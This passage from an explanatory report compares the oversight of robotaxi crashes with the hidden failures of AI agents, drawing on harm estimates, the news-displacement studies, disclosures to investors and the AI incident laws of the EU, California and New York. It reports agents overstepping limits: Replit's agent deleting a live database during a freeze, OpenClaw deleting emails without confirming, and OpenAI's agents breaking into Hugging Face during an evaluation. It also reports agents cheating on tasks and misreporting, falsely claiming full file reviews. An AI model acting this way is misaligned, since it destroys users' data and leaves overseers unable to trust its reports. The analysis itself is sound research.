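The registry also misses some failures because it excludes non-generative programs that decide who is eligible for something. A wrongful refusal of the knee scan could qualify if an agent built on a language model made it, but not if an older scoring program did, even though the refusal would cost the patient the same amount.

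Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it stands to gain if customers think agents are dangerous. They refuse to claim failure rates and they require a supporting quotation, both of which count in their favour. But a security company may be better at finding security weaknesses than dull bookkeeping errors, and security weaknesses and attacks make up four-fifths of the catalogue.

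### Famous digital failures and obscure physical ones

It would be simple to conclude that people notice physical failures and miss digital ones. Several well-known cases contradict this.

The record of how much damage an AI agent did can be unreliable even in a famous case. In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that it wiped out records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin, who was testing the agent, described the episode in a series of public posts, and Replit's chief executive publicly replied that the deletion was unacceptable. According to the agent's output, restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin restored it. Yet the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the organisation's monitor, refers to permanent data loss.

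In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her messages without asking. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Her post about this got nearly 10 million views, though Ahmed notes that her inbox may not have mattered much to anyone else.

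The catalogues differ on what happened. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry its editors created almost four months after the event, describes only an attempt to delete them. According to that entry, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, which condenses earlier text so that a long task fits within the amount a model can handle at once.

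The story spread partly because Yue was an expert in keeping AI under control and had lost control of her own assistant. Someone in another field with the same problem would probably have drawn much less attention. The speed of the deletions also mattered, because Yue might never have noticed if the agent had deleted only one message a week.

The attack on Hugging Face, over which California sued OpenAI, was also entirely digital. According to the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI's agents broke in during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and the news drew wide coverage.

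Deaths by suicide after long conversations with chatbots have also received heavy coverage, and families have sued the companies. These cases are harder to classify because the software produced only text but the harm was physical. The process was slow and private, but reporters and courts could examine a death on a particular date, the saved conversations and a grieving family's account.

An ordinary software error can also become public when it triggers a physical response. Jiao and colleagues describe a high school near Baltimore where a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police came and handcuffed the student. If a guard had looked at the image first and dismissed the alarm, few people would have heard of the error.

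Physical failures can go unnoticed too. For example, a robotaxi might stop on an unlit road two miles from the rider's home and end the trip. The rider walks home, complains through the app and gets a refund. There is no crash to report to NHTSA, and the episode may never appear in the news unless the rider filmed it or has a large following. The company knows where the car stopped but has little reason to tell anyone.

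Four features explain these cases better than whether the system was physical or digital. The failure happened at a clear moment, had an identifiable victim, left a record, and gave somebody a reason to speak about it, whether to warn others, win compensation or defend a reputation. The failures involving Lemkin's database and Yue's inbox had all four features. Crashes usually do too, which may be one reason physical machines account for nearly half of the registry's failures without an attacker.

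The refused scan has the first three, since the letter has a date, the patient has a name and the insurer has a file. The failure stays hidden because only people who work for the insurer could know that an agent made the mistake. A record therefore helps only if it shows that AI was involved and somebody outside the company can see it. The ledger agent's errors could become news within a day if a disgruntled employee checked the ledger against the files and sent a reporter the names of the underpaid customers.

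## Are the unnoticed harms larger?

The fourth premise is that unnoticed failures of AI agents do more harm in total than robotaxi crashes. Many failures may go unnoticed and still do little damage, so testing the premise requires adding up the harm on each side. People who complain about lopsided oversight usually assume the premise is true, and hardly anyone has tried to measure whether it is.

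### The denominator problem

Regulators can add up the harm from robotaxi crashes because companies have to report them. Nobody can count AI agents' hidden failures that way, but their harm can be estimated by checking a sample of the agents' work, measuring the average harm per task, and multiplying by the number of tasks. For most kinds of AI, nobody publishes the number of tasks.

In April 2026 Santoro called this the denominator problem. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be better at detecting or reporting failures, or businesses may be using twice as much AI. Without a measure of exposure, nobody can tell which. Miles driven largely solve the problem for cars. Deepfakes have no obvious unit, because one could count the fake files, the people who see them or the situations in which they could do damage.

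Santoro lists several possible units for health care: each model output, each decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and each patient encounter that involves any use of AI. Suppose that AI contributes to one injury in every 1,000 encounters, and that each encounter involves five recommendations and 300 outputs. The injury rate is then 1 per 1,000 encounters, 1 per 5,000 recommendations or 1 per 300,000 outputs, and a company selling the software could truthfully advertise the lowest rate. The choice of unit does not affect the total number of injuries calculated, provided that the rate and the exposure use the same unit. But even an accurate rate would not show how many of the injuries AI caused, because some patients would have been harmed without it.

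### How much harm robotaxis have done

Waymo's published rates imply about 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles, about three of which involved serious injury or death. These harms can be expressed in money with the values that the US Department of Transportation uses to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. In 2024 prices, the department values preventing a death at $13.7 million and preventing a minor injury at 0.3% of that, or about $41,000.

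If the three worst crashes killed one person each and the others caused one minor injury each, the total would be about $48 million. These assumptions probably overstate the harm from the worst three crashes and understate it for some of the others. The total also includes crashes that other drivers caused. Still, $50 million is a reasonable rough figure for the harm in Waymo's whole record, though it doesn't account for the chance of a future fault that injures people across the fleet.

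### A formula for hidden harm

The harm that agents do without anyone catching it is the product of four numbers:

**harm = tasks × failure rate × share of failures not caught × average loss per uncaught failure**

If agents do a billion tasks a year and fail at 1% of them, they fail 10 million times. If people miss 10% of those failures, a million go unnoticed, and at $20 each they cost $20 million a year.

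All four figures are invented. Even if the number of tasks were exact, each of the other three could easily be ten times too high or too low. If all three were off by that much in the same direction, the true harm would be either $20,000 or $20 billion. The low figure is less than the cost of one minor injury, and the high figure is 400 times the rough figure for Waymo.

All three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by the full amount. If each is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, and they vary independently, there is a two-thirds chance that the harm is between $2 million and $200 million. But the average over all the possibilities is about $200 million, ten times the original estimate, because the true harm can be at most $20 million below that estimate but could be billions above it.

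By the same formula, agents doing a billion tasks a year would match the robotaxis' $50 million of harm if the average task did five cents' worth. The invented ledger agent handles 500,000 records a year and makes 1,250 errors. At two dollars an error, it does half a cent of harm per record, so it would take 20,000 offices with such an agent to reach $50 million. If just one of the 1,250 errors delayed somebody's surgery at a cost of $50,000, the harm would rise to more than ten cents per record.

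A billion tasks a year is only about three for each person in the United States, so the real number may be much higher.

### A count that rose at least 5,000-fold

A case study by Mengesha and colleagues shows that incident databases are not a reliable substitute for these guesses, because their totals can be badly misleading. The study compared harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm with entries in the AI Incident Database. The researchers had a language model estimate how many instances of the harm each matching entry described, then added up the estimates. The total was two for 2024, both suicides, and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

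Six of the 12 entries for 2025 were not about individual people. Three of those described safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give bad answers. The other three were composite reports, each covering many people or chatbots, and two of these account for nearly all of the rise. One assessed chatbot personas, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. The other was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

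OpenAI's statement was about people at risk, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm. It also raised the count only because the company chose to publish it. A competitor with just as many users in distress could have published nothing and left the count unchanged.

The researchers themselves estimated a much smaller rise in harmful conversations, based on OpenAI's figures and web traffic data. They estimated that people in the US sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of them until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI released better models. On those assumptions, conversations with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

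So the estimated harm grew by about two-thirds while the database total grew at least 5,000-fold, and the average conversation became safer. The estimate is rough, and Mengesha and colleagues gave only 59% weight to their conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.

### How often agents fail

People who look for agents' failures find far more than catalogues list. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and the Agent Incident Registry has 487 records. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined logs of 20,574 real sessions between programmers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which the programmer objected to something the agent did. Many were trivial, such as an agent asking for confirmation after being told not to. The number of known incidents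 depends on how hard people look and what they count.

In the document-editing study by Laban and colleagues, the best model had damaged 3% of the content after two edits and 19% after 20, so the failure rate depends heavily on the length of the job. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the study as a stress test and says that it did not measure outcomes for users. It adds that commercial products can limit such damage by checking the model's work, but the invented insurance office does no checking.

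Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports another test, which measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model attempted 25 scenarios five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. In the December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%, nearly 80 times Astra's rate. A single failure rate for "AI agents" therefore means little unless one knows how much work each model does, which is the denominator problem again. The test also measures only how often agents cheat, not how much harm the cheating causes.

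Code is the easiest agent work for outsiders to inspect, because so much of it is public. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe, who examined 7,703 files labelled as AI-written in public repositories and found a detectable security weakness in 12.1%. Their study covers code that people had published, though it too counts errors rather than harm.

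*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) ran automated checks on the code before and after each of about 302,600 AI-written changes to public software. Depending on the AI assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of changes introduced at least one problem. But 89.3% of the problems were "code smells", which make a program harder to maintain without necessarily making it work any worse.

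*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) is more reassuring. It examined changes that agents had proposed to real projects and that nobody had discussed, and found that 98.53% would not alter the project's number of security flaws. This is a net figure, so a change that fixed one flaw and added another would count as harmless.

These results suggest that the 1% failure rate in the worked example is too low for many kinds of work, at least if every detectable error counts as a failure. They do not show how much worse agents are than people, because human programmers and clerks also make mistakes.

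### How many failures get past the user

An agent's own report can make its failures harder to catch. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems. The files were short enough for every model to handle at once. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap, so the agent misled its user in about 55% of all runs.

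Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. The test measured errors, but most of the models ran in the same software that customers use. The result also casts doubt on the assumption that the numbers in the harm formula vary independently. If agents that skip work also tend to hide it, a high failure rate will often go with a high share of uncaught failures, which makes very large totals more likely.

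Tang and colleagues studied real sessions but counted a failure only if the programmer objected to it in the conversation, so their data cannot show what share of failures went unnoticed. In 22.6% of the recorded failures, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time even as the overall rate of recorded failures fell.

Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring what share of problems in deployed work go uncaught. They found that 22.7% of the problems they tracked were still in the latest version of the software. Programmers may have seen some of these and not cared. Other problems did damage before anyone removed them. In one project, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, which made the program fail when it ran, and nobody fixed it for more than three weeks.

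All this evidence on the errors users miss comes from software and file reviews. Errors are harder to spot in work that a program cannot test, so users could miss a much larger share of them in an insurance ledger.

### What an uncaught failure costs

The evidence is weakest on the average loss. In 90.5% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the harm was extra effort or lost trust rather than irreversible damage. They used a language model to rate severity, and its ratings agreed with those of human experts only 64% of the time.

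Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents' misbehaviour, mostly from programmers' forums. A language model rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The complaints concern deployed agents and real losses, but nobody has verified them. People are also more likely to post about a wiped hard drive than a misspelled heading, so the sample probably overstates how bad the typical failure is.

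Suppose that a negligible failure costs nothing, a minor one $20, a significant one $500 and a severe one $20,000. With the shares above, the average failure would cost about $770, and severe failures would account for 88% of the total. A researcher could study hundreds of ordinary failures carefully and still get the total badly wrong by missing a few severe ones.

The harm an error causes depends on where somebody uses the model, so better tests of models would not solve this. Jiao and colleagues found that the harms to children in their 1,331 incidents were associated more often with deployment failures, governance failures or misuse than with defects in the model itself. They consider this finding provisional because two people coding the same incident often disagreed about the type of failure.

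### Robodebt

Automated errors spread across many people can do a lot of damage before a government acknowledges it. The best-documented case is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a data-matching program that followed a fixed and faulty rule. The program was not an AI agent, or even AI in the usual modern sense.

From 2015 the welfare agency compared people's benefit records with the tax office's records of their annual income. It divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as what they had earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, averaged $1,000 a fortnight over the year, and so seemed to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The agency asked people to prove otherwise, often with payslips that were years old, and demanded repayment from those who could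 not.

When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In the harm formula, every debt counts as a failure, 88% of the people paid something, and those who paid lost about A$1,970 on average. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

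The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts, and it was confident there had been other such deaths.

The money collected from Robodebt's victims was about ten times the rough figure for all of Waymo's crashes. But Robodebt is only a partial precedent for unnoticed failures, because many victims knew their debts were wrong and newspapers were reporting their complaints by early 2017. Government lawyers had raised doubts about the method's legality in 2014, before it began, but the government kept using it until November 2019. Officials were slow to admit that thousands of separate complaints had a common and unlawful cause.

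Robodebt is also a case people remember because it was so large. An automated scheme that overcharged a few hundred people by A$10 each would not have led to a royal commission, so Robodebt is evidence of how bad such a fault can get, but not of how often one occurs.

### Comparing money, errors and injuries

Errors have no common unit, so an untidy line of code can't sensibly be added to a false claim about having read a file. The measured error rates therefore can't be combined into a total until somebody estimates how much harm the errors do.

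Money and injuries are easier to compare, since governments already do it. But the US figure of $13.7 million per life is based on how much money people will give up to reduce small risks of death, not on what they would accept in exchange for certain death. Applied literally, it implies that taking a dollar each from 14 million people is slightly worse than killing one person.

Many people find that absurd. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that small harms to many people cannot add up to outweigh a severe harm to one. Anyone who agrees should ignore the two-dollar errors in the insurance ledger, however many there are, and ask how often agents' mistakes seriously hurt an individual. The delayed surgery would count, as would the worst effects of Robodebt, where losses that look modest on average were ruinous for some people. Scanlon's view therefore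 makes the premise harder to establish but does not refute it.

A dollar figure can also understate the harm to poor people. Losing A$1,970 can make someone who has just been on benefits miss a rent payment, while it is only an annoyance to someone with a good salary.

### What agents' benefits do to the sum

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents by replacing something worse. If the insurance clerks used to get one figure in every 200 wrong, the agent has halved the errors from 2,500 a year to 1,250, so its net harm is negative.

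The same rule would have to apply to robotaxis. Comparing Waymo's injury rate with the two estimates for human drivers suggests that its cars have avoided about 220 to 840 injury crashes, so its net harm is negative too. Agents would then satisfy the premise just by doing less good than robotaxis, which is not what people who worry about hidden failures mean.

Net harm is the right measure for deciding whether to use a technology. It is less useful for deciding where to direct oversight, because an agent that has halved errors still leaves 1,250 that somebody might cheaply prevent. The agent's benefits matter if oversight becomes so expensive that the office goes back to clerks who make twice as many mistakes. The gains and losses also fall on different people, since the office saves on wages while the customers receive too little money.

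### How well supported the premise is

Nobody has measured how much harm deployed agents cause through unnoticed errors. The evidence comes mainly from tests, which count errors rather than harm, and from real sessions and complaints, which cover failures that somebody noticed. This evidence does not establish that the unnoticed harm is larger.

Unnoticed agent failures are still more likely than not to cost more money in total than robotaxi crashes, because robotaxis have done so little harm. If agents fail at 10% of a billion tasks a year and people miss a fifth of those failures, roughly the share Liu and colleagues found for code, 20 million failures would go uncaught. At an average loss of $2.50 each, one year of them would equal the harm in Waymo's entire record. Most code smells cost far less than that, but a wrong insurance payment could easily cost more.

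The premise that the unnoticed harms are larger is much weaker if only serious injuries and deaths count. Robotaxis have been involved in few of these, and each is on record. AI agents that handle claims or medical appointments could plausibly cause some by delaying treatment, but none of these measurements would detect them.

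## Does attention to crashes leave less for agents?

The fifth premise is that people look less closely at AI agents because they are looking at robotaxi crashes. This is a stronger claim than that robotaxis get too much attention and agents too little, since both could be true without one causing the other. Attention to crashes could reduce attention to agents in a newsroom, where an editor who runs a crash story has less room for other stories, or in a legislature that has time for only one AI bill in a session. Lawmakers with a crash in mind could also write rules that apply only to similar failures.

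### When the Olympics displaced disasters

The best evidence that one news story can harm the people in another comes from foreign aid. In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the US government. A storm of about the same size had struck India a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered that one, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

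Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether the two storms were typical. They studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. About a tenth appeared on the networks' evening news, and 19% received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. Comparing covered disasters with uncovered ones would show little about whether coverage leads to aid, because worse disasters are more likely to get both. They therefore used two factors that affect coverage but are unrelated to how badly the victims need help. One was the Olympic Games. The other was news pressure, the number of minutes a typical broadcast gave to its top three news segments, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster.

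A disaster during the Olympics was about five percentage points less likely to make the news and six points less likely to get relief. When the top three segments took 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 3.9 points and the chance of relief by 2.8. If news pressure affects relief only by keeping disasters off the air, dividing one fall by the other gives the effect of coverage itself:

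**effect of coverage on the chance of relief = 2.8 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 0.72**

News coverage raised the chance of relief by an estimated 68 percentage points, but only for disasters whose coverage depended on what else was in the news. Across all disasters, the average effect was probably no more than 16 points, because some were certain to get aid and many had no chance of it, with or without coverage. The 68-point estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 25 points. Using the Olympics alone gives an effect of 110 points, which is impossible because a probability can't rise by more than 100.

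Big events might distract officials as well as journalists, so a lack of news coverage might not be why officials declare fewer disasters at those times. To check this, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the third of disasters with the highest news pressure each year. The estimated effect of coverage barely changed, though it became less precise. Officials have no obvious reason to declare more disasters just because the news is slow, so coverage remains the most likely explanation.

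The study shows that government action can depend on what else is in the news. But robotaxi crashes are a much smaller story than the Olympics. The networks ran an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day during the Games, whereas the AI Incident Database collected 565 reports about autonomous vehicles in more than ten years, or about one a week. Even if the database missed nine in ten reports, there would be about ten a week across all news outlets. The government responses also differ, because an ambassador could quickly release up to $25,000 in aid, while investigating a company's software takes much longer and needs more people to agree.

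Crash coverage also can displace only stories that would otherwise have run. An editor might drop an article about an agent that deleted a company's database and run one about a robotaxi crash instead. The wrong figures in the invented insurance ledger would go unreported even without the crash, because no reporter knows about them.

Coverage of one event can even make coverage of a similar one more likely. Networks were about seven percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on a different continent in the previous three days. If AI failures work the same way, a robotaxi crash could make editors more interested in agents' mistakes. Researchers could test this by comparing coverage of agent failures that became public in the same week as a viral robotaxi video with coverage of similar failures in other weeks.

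### Volcanoes and famines

Eisensee and Strömberg also calculated how many people must die in each type of disaster for it to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one person. They held the country, year, month and number of people affected constant.

| Type of disaster | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|
| Volcano | 1 |
| Earthquake | 2 |
| Fire | 12 |
| Storm | 280 |
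| Flood | 674 |
| Landslide | 882 |
| Epidemic | 1,696 |
| Drought | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 38,920 |

The order is more reliable than the numbers. The sample had only 38 food shortages, and moving that estimate by one standard error would multiply or divide the last figure by about five. The paper's introduction also gives the figure of roughly 40,000 for drought, which contradicts its table.

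Slow disasters rank near the bottom for news coverage because they offer "fewer spectacular events to report on", according to Andrew Natsios, who ran the US aid agency. A famine differs from an eruption in much the same way that an agent's scattered errors differ from a crash. But the difference in coverage doesn't show that one story displaces the other, because a network that finds famines dull will ignore them even when there is no eruption to cover. It supports the first premise, that vivid events get too much coverage, better than it supports the fifth.

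Eisensee and Strömberg suggest that news may affect domestic policy less than foreign policy, because people know more about their own country from experience. By the same reasoning, news may have a weaker effect on robotaxi policy, since San Francisco residents see robotaxis every day. The reasoning applies less to office agents, because few people see their errors.

### Sudden events and new laws

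Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that moves an issue up the public agenda. John Kingdon popularised it in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in *After Disaster* (1997) as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, affects a definable place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. A robotaxi dragging a pedestrian easily meets this definition, but the ledger agent's errors don't, because they happen every day and neither the public nor policymakers know about them.

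Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use it. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

A law passed after an accident can also address problems that the accident didn't involve. In the early 1960s the public learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that also required drug companies to prove that their products worked. A useless drug is easy to miss, since a patient who doesn't recover will probably blame the illness. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pressing for drug legislation before the scandal and had a bill ready. A terrible robotaxi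 crash might likewise help pass a law requiring checks on AI agents, if someone had already drafted one.

Politicians may still prefer to respond to accidents rather than prevent them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) quotes a study in which Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. By the same logic, a governor would get more credit for punishing a company after a crash than for paying auditors to check insurance ledgers. That would leave too little money both for checking agents and for preventing crashes, so the crashes themselves would not be the cause of the shortfall.

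### Inspectors who cannot change jobs

The main objection to the fifth premise is that a road safety agency cannot regulate office software. If NHTSA closed every investigation of Waymo, its investigators would only have more time for other defects, such as frozen camera screens and broken car seats. California's DMV has no power over insurance offices either.

The closest federal counterpart to NHTSA for AI agents is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models but cannot regulate them. The center is in the Commerce Department and NHTSA is in the Transportation Department, and different congressional subcommittees write their budgets. More money for one could mean less for the other when Congress divides total spending among the subcommittees. But both also compete with courts, housing, space exploration and many other programs at that stage, so robotaxi oversight would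 account for very little of any funding shortage at the center.

Competition for people's time is more plausible where the same people could take either case. A state attorney general's consumer lawyers might have to choose between suing a robotaxi company and investigating an insurer, a legislator may have only one technology adviser, and a newspaper's AI reporter certainly has to choose what to cover. Cutting back on robotaxi oversight might free up some of these people's time.

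### What the law counts as an incident

Crashes could still influence the oversight of agents if lawmakers assumed that AI failures generally look like crashes. The laws that require companies to report AI incidents leave out most quiet failures, though not always because lawmakers made that assumption.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Under *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must tell national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. A reasonable likelihood that the AI was responsible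 is enough to require a report.

This definition covers more than accidents. The European Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. The consultants Seghir and van den Broek add that an indirect link between the system and the harm is enough, such as when an AI system's output nudges a person towards a harmful decision. A hiring agent that rejected older applicants without anyone noticing could therefore meet the definition, even if no one was injured.

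The duty has little practical effect yet because it is one of the high-risk rules the EU has postponed. The rules will apply from 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and from 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Even then, the law won't cover the ledger agent's two-dollar errors, because they aren't serious harm to property and the agent probably isn't high-risk. It may not cover the refused knee scan either. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance but not deciding claims, although it does include public bodies' decisions about who is eligible for health care. The reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so companies never have to report an error that nobody has noticed.

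Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). But Mengesha and colleagues point out that this duty applies only to the model's provider, not to businesses that use the model. An insurer, for example, doesn't have to tell the AI Office that its agent has been refusing valid claims, and the model's maker may have no way of knowing. The maker's own products are easier to supervise because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendment put the AI Office in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

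California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It applies to developers of the most advanced models and recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", which the California State Assembly sets out:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
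- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says deception is reportable only if it also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

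The billing agent that overcharges a million customers by 40 cents a month would take 208 years to reach $1 billion in overcharges, and even then its errors would not be a single incident. SB 53 could also miss a death if no one had lost control of the model. For example, an agent might misread a policy and refuse a scan that would have found a tumour, and the patient might die.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It therefore leaves out much the same failures. But developers get only 72 hours to report, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's Department of Financial Services, which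 will enforce the act, also regulates insurers, so it may be better able to find a faulty claims agent through its ordinary insurance examinations than through RAISE reports.

These laws have gaps, but not because lawmakers copied crash reporting too closely. Copying the robotaxi rules would have made AI companies report far smaller failures. NHTSA requires a report if a tow truck takes a robotaxi away after a crash, whereas California's AI law, SB 53, usually requires one only after an injury, a death or a catastrophe. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, while NHTSA can fine a company up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

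The cost to companies is a more likely reason for the narrow definitions. New York's governor objected that the original RAISE Act would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Discrete events are also easier to write into law, because a company needs to know what it must report before it can fairly be fined for not reporting it.

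### What companies tell investors

Crashes and other AI failures appear side by side in companies' reports to investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires registered companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a misleading statement can bring legal liability. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared those disclosures with AI incidents in three public databases.

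The researchers began with 9,001 incidents and found 1,901 in which a company involved had filed reports both before and after. They sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next report. Companies disclosed 67% of what the study calls system failures, including false output, malfunctions and security weaknesses, but only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to independent news outlets.

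Companies that disclose many types of risk will match some incidents by luck, so Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. After shuffling, companies had warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. Chance therefore cannot explain why companies so rarely disclose social harms.

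Salience probably can't explain it either, since disinformation gets plenty of news coverage. More likely, investors care about harm that costs the company money. For example, companies failed to disclose 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation, perhaps because a fake advertisement costs its victims money but usually not the platform that showed it.

The study's figures over time are evidence against the idea that attention to crashes leaves less for agents. Companies warned about car accidents first and about other software later. Between 2016 and 2019, all 36 of the system failures that companies disclosed involved Tesla, which had warned investors early about accidents with its driver assistance. Between 2024 and 2026, companies disclosed 307 failures, of which 165 involved Alphabet and 56 involved Tesla. The share of failures that companies did not disclose fell from 61%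 to 19%.

Companies had warned of the risk in advance in 58% of incidents when they supplied the AI system, but in only 24% when they merely used it. The insurance office would count as a user.

The databases rely on news coverage, so this evidence excludes errors that nobody noticed. The matching criteria are also loose, because one general sentence about unreliable AI can count as a warning. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), so investors usually have to learn what went wrong from the news.

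### Catastrophes and clerical errors

AI companies' safety teams could look for quiet failures directly, since they can see how people use their products, but their published research suggests they mostly study other things. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six universities. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Problems that arise in use, such as bias, got less attention over time, and research on health care and finance had large gaps.

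Published papers are an incomplete guide to what companies do. A company that sells an accounting agent has commercial reasons to reduce the agent's errors, and it may treat that work as product engineering and never publish it. But customers press a company to fix only the errors they notice, so this incentive is weakest for failures that are hard to notice.

Much of the remaining safety work concerns catastrophes. Anthropic, for example, argued in its risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals their developers did not intend was low. In October 2026, METR assessed that argument in its "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report". METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the report "far from adequate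 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

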